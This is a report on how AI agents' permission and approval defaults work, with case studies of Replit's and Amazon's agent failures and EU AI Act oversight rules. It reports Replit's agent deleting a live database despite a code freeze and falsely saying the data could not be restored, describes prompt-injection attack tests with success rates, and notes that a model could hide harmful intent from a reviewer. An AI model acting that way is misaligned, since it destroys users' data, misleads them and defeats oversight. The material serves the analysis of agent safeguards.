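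In attack tests, people and automated systems sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a reviewer to provide a guarantee. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act entirely inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check. For example, it could alter a project's deployment script, and the script might do damage when someone later ran it outside the sandbox.

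## Consumer agents that browse, buy and use a computer

A sandbox suits a coding agent because most of its work happens in one folder on one machine. An agent that orders groceries or answers email works in accounts on other companies' servers, so a boundary around the user's own files offers little protection. The agent needs access to the shop to order anything, and that access also lets it order the wrong thing.

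Mistakes are also harder to undo. A programmer can usually recover committed work from version control, but a sent email can't be undone that way. A shop may take back an unwanted purchase, but on its own terms. In a logged-in account, the website normally treats an agent's click as the customer's own, whether it archives a newsletter or cancels a flight.

People who don't write code at least understand these actions, which probably helps explain why the participants in Yan's study refused bad requests far more often than Anthropic's testers did. The case for removing approval prompts is therefore weaker for a shopping assistant than for a coding agent.

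### Auto mode in the Claude apps

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, but didn't list the apps. The change covered the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic gave no date for Enterprise plans, but said it would email administrators before the change reached their organisations. Individuals and small teams had also got the change first in Claude Code.

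Anthropic says it used its tests of Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the results may not carry over well from coding to other tasks. Anthropic has the reviewer focus on actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Actions of this last kind are fairly unusual in a coding project and worth checking. But when an assistant handles someone's correspondence, almost every useful action involves sending something to another person, so the reviewer has to judge whether the user wanted each message sent to its recipients.

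Suppose a football coach asks Claude to "tell the parents that practice has moved". Claude finds a contact list and emails all forty addresses, including two families who left the club last year. The coach asked for the message, the recipients look plausible and the email destroys nothing, so the reviewer has little reason to block it. If Claude had asked for approval first, the coach might have spotted the two names, or might have approved the email without checking the list.

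xAI, the company behind the Grok models, handles risky actions differently in its assistant. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, automatic review is on by default there too, but where Claude's reviewer would block an action, xAI's has the Bot ask the user first. In Yan's study, asking people protected them less than refusing outright would have, but it also let more of the necessary work go ahead.

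xAI also has a rule for a situation that coding agents seldom face, where several people share a conversation with the agent. In group chats, approval has to come from whoever sent the message that the Bot is responding to, and there is no "Always allow" option.

### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome lets Claude read pages and click on websites in the user's browser. Anthropic offers it on every paid plan. As of early August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* listed three permission modes: "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". The guide didn't specify which mode users start in, and it predates the October change.

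Manual approval involves fewer prompts than its name suggests. According to the setting's short description, Claude asks before each action. According to the longer one, Claude writes a plan listing the websites it will use and its approach, then works independently once the user approves. It asks again if it needs another website or reaches a sensitive step. Having users approve a plan instead of each action may be a good tradeoff, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. But a plan to "reply to the landlord" doesn't show the user what the reply will contain.

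On some websites Claude needs approval for every action. The prompt there lets the user allow the one action, decline it, or always allow actions on that site. After "always allow", Claude still asks before it:

- downloads a file
- enters potentially sensitive information into a page
- grants an authorisation, such as giving another app access to an account

Anthropic requires explicit permission in every mode for sensitive information, authorisations and changes to the permission settings. Downloads are not on that list, so a user who skips all approvals may not see a prompt for them.

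Whatever the user has permitted, Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases or financial transactions, creating accounts, permanently deleting emails or files, downloading files from untrusted sources, or following instructions it finds in emails or web pages. The last rule is harder to enforce than the others because the model can mistake an instruction hidden in an email for part of the task, whereas a checkout page is fairly easy to recognise.

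Neither list includes sending a message. If a user always allows actions on a webmail site, no rule in the guide requires Claude to ask before it sends an email from that account. In the automatic mode, a reviewer would still check the email first. Anthropic advises users to supervise Claude closely, or return to manual approval, for work involving money, "messages sent as you" or important files.

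Granting permission by website works poorly because actions on the same site can carry very different risks. Always allowing a recipe site carries little risk, but always allowing a webmail site covers both reading a newsletter and sending a resignation email. "Always allow" is best kept for sites where no click could do the user much harm. Users can review and revoke their approved sites in the extension's settings, which also include a history of permissions.

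On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can add an allowlist, which confines Claude to approved sites, or a blocklist, which keeps it off particular ones. Users can't override either list. The lists don't limit what Claude does on the sites it can visit, so a company that allows its own customer database lets Claude open customer records and, if the employee's account has editing rights, change them.

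### Hidden instructions on web pages

Prompt injection is a more serious threat to a browser agent than to an agent that stays inside a project, because a browser agent reads text that strangers wrote and acts in accounts where the user is signed in. The evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs included browser tasks that the agent had to do through screenshots. The attacks were designed to cause harm that a user couldn't reverse, such as financial fraud, stolen data or phishing for passwords.

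Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports these success rates for the attacks:

| Agent | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Auto mode | None |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

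A rate of 5.83% is about 42 successes in 720 attempts. That rate would be of little use to someone attacking a single careful company, but a criminal who emails a million people needs only a tiny fraction of their agents to obey. Even a result of zero wouldn't rule this out, because no successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and these attempts weren't independent, since they repeated 72 scenarios.

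Trajectory Labs also fixed the attacks in advance, tuning them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than any model in the comparison. A real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the current model. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

The evaluation is weaker evidence about the products consumers use, because Trajectory Labs built its own browser connection for both agents and left out the safeguards in each company's Chrome extension. With those safeguards, the agents might do better than they did in the test, or the safeguards might interfere with real work often enough that people turn them off.

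### Agents that act before anyone asks

Auto mode's reviewer compares an action with what the user asked for. A proactive agent watches a person's accounts and decides what needs doing, so there may be no request to compare its actions with. Permission then has to come from a standing instruction or from an approval at the time of the action.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an agent app that monitors a user's connected accounts, sends a short brief each morning and interrupts during the day only when something needs attention. It can also take on tasks such as scheduling meetings and building sales forecasts. Anthropic opened a waitlisted preview to Pro and Max subscribers in the United States on 21 October.

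Anthropic gives two accounts of who approves Duet's actions. In the introduction, it promises that Duet "checks with you before it acts on your behalf", but in the part on safety, it says the auto mode reviewer approves actions. These could both be true if Duet asks about some actions and leaves the others to the reviewer. Anthropic also says it built Duet to decide when to check with the user first, so whether Duet asks would depend partly on the model's judgment. Subscribers can't tell from this whether Duet will ask before declining a meeting, for example.

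Duet also has a separate classifier that checks each message for leaks of sensitive information. This safeguard matters more for correspondence than for code, because an agent that reads and sends email must constantly decide who should receive which information. Anthropic prevents Duet from directly seeing passwords and sign-in tokens.

Duet's intended users include small-business owners, but the preview was available only on individual plans. An accountant who connects a mailbox containing clients' tax records would have no administrator to set limits, and would have to rely on Duet's defaults or choose stricter settings.

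OpenAI released proactive agents called dots on 29 September. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own, partly through Custom Rules, and OpenAI adds a separate check before a dot acts.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of how this might divide up a task. Without being asked, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and reads the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request only once the user approves. OpenAI mentions no approval in another household example, where a dot helps rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event, although that affects other people's plans as well.

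Controls are stricter for actions with obvious consequences. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security news site, describes OpenAI's help pages as they stood in early December. OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or booking. The user must take over to change a password or transfer money.

| Action | Claude in Chrome, early August 2026 | ChatGPT dot, early December 2026 |
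|---|---|---|
| Open a new website | In manual mode, asks unless the approved plan lists the site | Asks if the user has selected "Always ask" |
| Sign in to a website | Asks before entering sensitive information | Asks to use a saved login, then stays signed in |
| Buy something | Not permitted | Asks first |
| Transfer money | Not permitted | The user has to do it |

A dot has three settings for the websites it may open. Xcelcor tells readers to "keep" "Always ask", which suggests that this is the default, but doesn't say so. OpenAI advises against "Always allow". A dot set to "Always ask" would stop before its first visit to a site, unlike the ChatGPT agent mode that Michael and Roesner tested.

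Since 2 December, a dot has been able to log in with a saved password after the user approves. It stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval covers everything it does in the account during that time. To end the session earlier, the user has to clear the site's cookies in the settings for the dot's browser. When logins are saved in the password manager 1Password, the model never receives the password, but an agent misled by hidden instructions can still do plenty of damage in an open account. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

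Xcelcor found that OpenAI hadn't published a list of the websites where dots can sign in. It suggests that people start with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leave their bank for later.

### How a dot pays

On 13 November OpenAI introduced a payment system for its agents, which it developed with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It began with dots for Pro subscribers in the United States. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises "a security check for every purchase".

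*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a purchase with the wallet works. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network then issues a token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real details. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, which could help settle whether the agent followed its instructions.

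This is a better approval prompt than most coding agents offer. It shows the important facts in plain language, and the experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that people refuse more bad requests when a prompt includes more information. But the fingerprint only proves who approved the purchase, not that they read the total. In Yan's study, about a third of people approved the unrequested $25 lounge pass even when they were prompted for every action.

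OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Such a limit would work like a sandbox. It would hold however badly the agent misread the request, but it wouldn't block unwanted actions within its bounds. For example, an agent with a $150 limit for a trip could still buy the traveller six unwanted lounge passes.

Other companies also restrict these agents, whatever the user has chosen. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site. The financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking AI agents. OpenAI warns that some websites may block agents unintentionally, and that fraud systems may decline or cancel purchases that customers approved.

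### Connected apps on personal and business accounts

An agent doesn't need a browser to send an email if the user has connected the mailbox directly. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* described four levels of permission for connected apps at the start of September, before OpenAI launched dots:

| Level | Reading | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Runs | Asks |
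| Allow low-risk actions | Runs if low-risk | Low-risk changes run; ChatGPT may ask about others or refuse them |
| Allow all actions | Runs | Runs, if the app supports the action |

OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, deleting a file, changing who can see a document and making a purchase may need more review. These settings are an improvement, since Michael and Roesner had found a few months earlier that nobody could approve an action in ChatGPT's chat mode ahead of time.

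OpenAI doesn't clearly state in the article which level is the default. It writes that "Allow low-risk actions" applies when no other policy overrides it. This could mean that the level applies to people who have never chosen one, or only that other policies take priority. Under the first reading, ChatGPT may already be making small changes, without asking, in the mailbox of someone who connected it and never opened the settings.

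When ChatGPT asks for approval to act in an app, a person with an eligible personal account may see "Always allow", which lets ChatGPT take supported actions in that app from then on without asking. OpenAI doesn't offer this option to members of a managed workspace, whose prompts may follow the organisation's policy instead. An employee therefore can't use one prompt to turn off later ones, as many Claude Code users have done for shell commands. The restriction covers only approval prompts, and an existing workspace policy may already permit more.

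OpenAI warns that restricting an app's direct actions doesn't necessarily restrict the information ChatGPT retrieves from synced data. If a company blocks ChatGPT from opening files in its storage service, their contents could still appear in an answer because an earlier sync had copied them.

### Access to a feature is a separate decision

Most differences between consumer and business plans concern who gets a feature at all. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 have eleven entries, and eight of them treat plans differently:

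| Feature | Individual plans | Team and Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Finance, which links bank and investment accounts | Pro, Max and Ultra, in the US only | Not included |
| Monthly recap of a person's use of Claude | Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | Not included |
| File transfers with connected apps | Rolling out on Pro, Max and Ultra | Off until an owner turns them on |
| Computer use, in which Claude sees the screen and works in desktop apps | No change in November | Beta, rolling out gradually |
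| New version of projects | No change in November | An owner turns it on; for eligible Team organisations it starts turning on from 9 December unless an owner objects |
| Claude Meetings, which adds Claude to video calls | Not included | Beta |
| Project tags for tracking costs | Not included | Eligible Enterprise organisations only |
| New security and administration controls | Not included | Enterprise only |

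Anthropic doesn't explain these differences in the notes, but most of them are consistent with letting whoever the information belongs to decide how Claude uses it. A person can decide to show Claude their own bank balance, while files in a company's storage belong to the company, so an owner decides whether Claude may move them. The new projects feature fits this less well, because an Enterprise owner has to switch it on but in eligible Team organisations it is on unless the owner opts out, even though a small company's files belong to it just as much as a large company's do.

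None of the eleven entries specifies which actions need a person's approval. Computer use comes closest, since Claude can work only in the desktop apps that the user allows. But allowing an app, like always allowing a website, doesn't determine what Claude may do there.

File transfers show why enabling a feature and deciding how its actions are checked should be treated as separate decisions. Suppose the owner of a small law firm turns on file transfers. A solicitor later asks Claude to put a contract in a client's shared folder, and Claude picks the folder of another client with a similar name. Turning on the feature doesn't determine whether anyone checks this transfer. That depends on the session's permission mode and on the firm's policy for the connected app, which an owner can set to "Blocked" or "Needs approval". An administrator may review a feature carefully before enabling it and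 still leave the checks on its actions at the vendor's defaults.

OpenAI has been more willing than Anthropic to turn on a new agent for large organisations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, Enterprise employees at first needed an administrator to enable dots for their role. From 18 November, dots became available by default in eligible Enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces unless an administrator opted out. Subscribers to Plus, a cheaper individual plan, got them two weeks later. This default lets each employee create a dot but doesn't determine how much the dot may do without asking.

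Anthropic has been merging its chatbot with Cowork, so that people no longer choose between a conversation and an agent. The combined version came to Pro and Max in September. It reached Enterprise on 23 October, with administrators controlling access by role, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). Anthropic scheduled it to turn on by default for existing Team organisations on 1 December.

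Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience* explains that every conversation begins as a chat and moves into an agent session when the task needs one, without asking the user to switch. If that session also starts in auto mode, someone who only typed a question can end up with an agent running code without having chosen the agent or its permission mode. The agent works on a separate virtual machine, which protects the user's computer unless they have linked it. Owners can also decide which internet addresses the code may reach, from none to all.

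A Team owner could keep the separate chat and Cowork products by selecting "Keep disabled" before 1 December. Anthropic plans to retire those products on 1 February 2027 and move their remaining users to the combined version, except in organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement.

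## Replit and Amazon: two production failures and the settings blamed for them

Most of the evidence on approvals comes from planted commands, scripted exercises and vendors' own logs. Two failures on live systems let outsiders examine real settings because the companies responded publicly. In July 2025, the AI agent built into Replit, a platform for building apps from plain-language descriptions, deleted a customer's live database. In December 2025, a feature of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, stopped working, and press reports linked the failure to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

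### Replit: one database for building and for live data

On 18 July, Jason Lemkin posted that Replit's agent had deleted his app's database, even though he had declared a code freeze, an order to make no more changes. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had spent nine days building the app with the agent. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

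The agent could reach the live data because Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use. Lemkin hadn't granted this access and didn't know about it; SaaStr wrote in its account that "we never thought" the development and live databases would be the same. In the forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a user who asked how to protect live data learned that Replit didn't directly support separate databases. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), writing that "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" and calling this unacceptable.

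The freeze failed to restrain the agent because it existed only as text. Lemkin had repeated it in the conversation, and an instruction file included the line "No more changes without explicit permission," according to Analytics India Magazine. Such text influences what a model does, but nothing outside the model enforced the freeze on the database. Anthropic recommends a deny rule over a message in Claude Code for the same reason. Replit had no equivalent way to enforce a freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that the agent broke a freeze again on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin complained about this.

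The cause of the agent's action is much less certain. Lemkin posted messages in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty. A model's explanation of its own action may be plausible without describing what caused it. Lemkin didn't publish the full prompts or sequence of events, as The Stack pointed out, so outsiders can't check whether an ambiguous request came shortly before the deletion.

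The agent wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback feature had worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described this feature and said it covered database changes. Masad attributed the error to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Despite the recovery, the AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still refers to "permanent data loss" (OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025)).

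### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced separate development and production databases, which Replit soon released in beta. According to the changelog by Palmer (2025), by 1 August the agent could also consult Replit's documentation, and a new database screen made it easier to tell the two databases apart. Replit later added Plan Mode, which lets users discuss work with the agent without it changing any code. Build mode remained the default, according to Replit's announcement, quoted in PulseAugur's *Replit enhances AI coding with safer deployments and enterprise data integrations*. In September, Replit (2025) introduced four autonomy levels, from working through a task list to planning alone.

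Some customers saw the new labels before they had the protection. In the thread *Development Database?*, a user noticed that Replit now labeled a database of real customers' data as the development database, and asked where the production one was. Another user replied that only the interface had changed so far. Anyone who trusted the label during that period might have let the agent experiment on live records.

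Replit says in its current documentation that the agent can't modify the production database, though for most apps it can read production data through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, still reach the production database when the user publishes an update. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy, and waits for the user's approval.

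Replit also turns on data recovery by default. It keeps a continuous history of each production database from the time the database is created, so the owner can restore the data to any second in the past seven days. Customers on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can extend this to 28 days. The documentation doesn't describe any difference between plans in how the agent is restricted.

### Amazon: two accounts of one interruption

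The Financial Times reported on 20 February 2026 that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. Amazon soon published a rebuttal and sent a shorter statement to The Decoder, which had covered the story in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

| Point | Financial Times, citing employees and others | Amazon |
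|---|---|---|
| Extent | 13 hours, one system used by customers | "Brief"; one cost-tracking service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of two regions in mainland China |
| Kiro's action | Decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | Not addressed in the public statements |
| Access | AI tools got the same permissions as the engineers using them | A misconfigured role gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected" |
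| Approval | No second person had to approve, though this was the normal practice | By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent work "without intervention" | User error, "not AI" |

The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving an older Amazon coding tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then in its public reply called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Too little is public about the incident to analyse it.

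The two accounts of the December interruption conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. If the engineer's role was too broad and Kiro worked with the engineer's permissions, Kiro could do things that nobody had meant to allow. That would explain how a deletion was possible, but not the decision to delete. Amazon argues that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action. Excessive permissions could indeed affect any of these, but a person with the same role would still have had to decide that deletion was a good repair.

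Amazon's point about authorisation leaves a larger gap, because the company hasn't said whether Kiro's default was in force. Either it was and somebody approved the destructive step, or somebody had turned it off or allowed that kind of command in advance. The phrase "without intervention" suggests that the prompts were off, but an employee might also use it to describe an engineer clicking "yes" without reading. AWS's current documentation can't settle the question because it dates from after the incident. It describes a narrower default, in which Kiro's editor applies file edits immediately but asks before running commands (AWS's *Privacy and security*).

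Amazon afterwards added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder argued that this is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of simple user error. The criticism isn't strong, because peer review is an ordinary remedy for human mistakes and Amazon would have had reason to require it whether or not user error caused the failure.

### Four possible causes

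An agent's destructive action can result from the model's choice, the permission the agent started with, the access it inherited, or the lack of effective human review. The distinction matters because a vendor or administrator can change the last three with a setting.

| Possible cause | Replit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choice | The agent changed data during a freeze; the reason is unknown | Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment; Amazon hasn't confirmed it |
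| Starting permission | No approval prompt stopped the command | Amazon says Kiro asks by default; whether it asked here is unknown |
| Inherited access | The shared database put live data within reach | The engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Human review | Lemkin had forbidden changes, but nothing made the agent wait | The second approval that was normal at AWS wasn't required |

Excessive access is the best-supported cause in both cases, because each company acknowledged it. It was not enough by itself, since many other Replit customers had apps with a shared database and their agents presumably left most of the data alone. But the model's choice is the hardest of the four causes to control in advance, whereas blocking an agent from writing to a database protects the data from bad choices, misread requests and hidden instructions.

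Replit built the agent's excess permissions into the product, so every customer had them unless they arranged otherwise. Amazon says its agent had excess permissions because someone misconfigured a role. "User error" is a fair but incomplete description of the Amazon case, because when an agent automatically works with its user's full permissions, any such mistake becomes part of the agent's default oversight settings.

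### The defaults that would have prevented the harm

Separate databases would have prevented the Replit deletion, as long as the agent had no access to the live one, but they add work. Thom acknowledges in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that a single database made changes simpler. With two, Replit has to apply each structural change to the live database when the user publishes, which can briefly interrupt the app. If the user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the data in it. Recovery also takes more steps, because rolling back the code no longer affects live data. Some of Replit's customers have never managed software before. In the thread *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a user complained that Replit had provided the tools with little explanation of why or how to use them.

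These drawbacks seem small compared with losing a whole customer database. The separation also improves the remaining approval step, because the user makes one decision when publishing, with the risky changes flagged. Previously, the agent's commands could reach live data at any time.

Lemkin would probably have refused a prompt such as "Delete every record in your live database?", since he had just banned all changes. But an agent building an app alters the app's database constantly. If Replit asked about every alteration, customers would soon face the stream of prompts that Claude Code users learned to approve or avoid. Asking only before deletions would interrupt customers much less, but Replit would need a dependable way to recognise every command that deletes something. A freeze that let users block all writes would also have worked, but it couldn't be the default because the agent would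 never be able to build anything.

For Amazon, the most direct protection would have been to give the agent a separate role that couldn't delete a production environment, even if the engineer's own role could. This would slow repairs that need a deletion, because an engineer would have to request wider access or run the command personally, probably while a service was already failing. It would have little effect on routine work, because most coding tasks don't involve deleting a live system.

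Amazon instead required peer review for production access, and the safeguards it named included no new limit on agents. Each review takes a second engineer's time, and its value depends on how carefully that engineer reads. If two people each missed 86% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and missed them independently, about three quarters of the commands would still get past both. Engineers who know the system should do better, but both can start approving requests out of habit.

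Kiro's own approval prompt wasn't enough to prevent the failure, whichever version of events is right. Either the engineer could proceed without it, or it appeared and the engineer approved the action.

### Did the professional organisation oversee its agent better?

Lemkin is a fair stand-in for a customer without engineers or an administrator, but not for a typical consumer. He runs a business and, according to The Register, ran up $607.70 in charges within days on top of the $25-a-month individual plan. Amazon sells cloud services, built the agent itself, and had roles, peer review and a formal process for examining failures. If the Financial Times described the December interruption accurately, professional organisations don't always supervise agents better. AWS had protections, but the role was misconfigured and the second approval was optional in practice.

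Pressure to use AI may also lead a company's employees to supervise it less carefully. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. No evidence connects this target to the December failure. A customer like Lemkin doesn't face the same pressure, because no manager tracks how often he uses the agent.

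Amazon was better protected than Lemkin because the damage was more limited and it could change its own rules afterwards. The interruption affected one service in one region, while Lemkin's agent emptied the whole database. Amazon could then make peer review compulsory for everyone with production access. Lemkin couldn't change how Replit connected agents to data, so he had to wait for Replit to do it. Replit's change benefited every customer, which is an advantage of fixing a consumer default over fixing one company's rules.

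An AI tool can also contribute to a failure without having permission to act. In March 2026, after outages on its shopping site, Amazon said one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. An approval prompt would not have caught this, because a person carried out the action. AI's role in the other outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) noted that internal documents seen by two news organisations had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but Amazon's public account contradicts this.

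Two cases can disprove the claim that organisations always supervise agents better than individuals do, but not the claim that they usually do. Testing the second claim would require the number of agent actions on live systems at companies and among individuals, and the share that caused harm. Neither Amazon nor Replit has published such figures. Nobody can infer the rates from news coverage, because it misses failures that customers or employees keep quiet about. These two became known because Lemkin posted daily to a large audience and AWS employees talked to a newspaper. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't test that without the counts.

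## What laws and official guidance require

No rule in the EU's AI Act, US consumer protection law, the September 2026 White House accord or Singapore's guidance on agents sets a default level of approval for AI agents or distinguishes between subscription tiers. Replit and Amazon each decided for themselves what to change after their agents' failures. The AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to certain uses.

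### How the EU divides the work of oversight

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or it may serve a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

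The provider and the deployer share the oversight of a high-risk system. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

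Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

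The EU AI Act doesn't settle whether protection should come from the vendor's default or from the customer's own procedures. Suppose a vendor sells an agent that rejects job applicants by email. The vendor could build in an approval prompt before each rejection, or it could leave the prompt out and write in the instructions that a recruiter must check every batch. In the second case, Article 26 would make the employer responsible for having someone do the checks. Article 14 allows either approach if it suits the risk.

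Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. It doesn't list approving each action in advance. This is a significant gap for agents, because a recruiter can reverse a ranking in a spreadsheet but can't recall a rejection email that an agent has sent. A provider whose agent takes irreversible steps would probably struggle to satisfy Article 14 with a stop button alone, but this is untested because the duty doesn't apply yet.

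Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a specific number of human approvals only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer of such a system can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

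### Being aware of over-reliance

Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the provision as a requirement to enable awareness.

A vendor could arguably meet this modest requirement with a warning or a training page, even if users don't then read the output more carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents reported less careful approvals than other developers. This finding gives little reason to expect that awareness alone makes people careful, although knowing about incidents is different from knowing about one's own over-reliance.

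The evidence is better for changing what the prompt shows. Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers refused more harmful requests when the prompt gave them the history and consequences of an action. A provider could include this information under its duty to help overseers interpret the output. But Article 14 doesn't set a maximum miss rate, so a provider could comply without showing that its overseers catch most bad actions.

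### Why most agents fall outside these duties

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents. The Act's general definitions of AI systems and models cover them, and so do its bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to agents that count as high-risk. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

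The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it could wipe a company's live database. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, says that a powerful model doesn't make an agent high-risk either, but that connecting a document summariser to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants may, because that is a different use.

A system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents taken together. The law firm Freshfields reports that under the draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the draft guidelines also give human involvement no weight in deciding whether a system is high-risk, so approval prompts don't change the classification. A recruiter who switches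 a screening agent from auto mode to Manual still has a high-risk system.

The oversight duties for Annex III uses were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 applies to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### One agent, two jobs

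Suppose Marta runs a small company in Lisbon and pays for an agent on an individual plan. On Saturday she asks it to buy running shoes for under €120. On Monday she gives it 200 applications for a sales job and asks for the best ten.

| | Buying shoes | Choosing ten applicants |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | No | Normally yes, because recruitment is an Annex III use |
| Marta's duties | None, because the use is private | A deployer's, and possibly a provider's |
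| Vendor's duties under Article 14 | None | A provider's, if it intends or promotes the agent for recruitment |
| When the oversight duties begin | Never | 2 December 2027 |

*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes an exemption for private use. It frees Marta from a deployer's duties for her private use on Saturday, but the vendor still has to follow the transparency rules.

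If the vendor never intended the agent for hiring, Marta may have to take on the provider's duties as well. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, says that under Article 25 a business that repurposes a general system for an Annex III use becomes its provider. Dividing the work among several smaller agents wouldn't help, because under the draft guidelines a combination that influences a hiring decision counts as one system. Marta would then be responsible for the design of a product she can't change beyond choosing its permission settings.

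A recruiter's plan tier doesn't affect her duties. Even on a personal subscription, she has more of them than an employee of a multinational who uses an enterprise plan to summarise meeting notes.

The agent's default oversight settings could easily check the wrong task. OpenAI designed its dots to ask before making a payment, so a dot would stop before buying the shoes. But an agent can rank the applicants just by reading files and writing a new one. Both Codex and Claude Code in auto mode allow this inside a project without asking. Vendors designed these checks mainly to prevent damage to files, accounts and money, and an unfair shortlist damages none of them. Marta would need to check the ranking another way, such as by reading the agent's reasons and some of the 190 applications it passed over. Under Article 26, she would also have to tell the applicants that she was using the system.

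Other laws may protect the applicants before December 2027. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of agents also have duties under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and its Cyber Resilience Act. The GDPR already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. UK data protection law, as amended in 2025, similarly depends on whether a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. A recruiter who approves the agent's list without reading it may not meet that standard.

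### United States: the accuracy of the label

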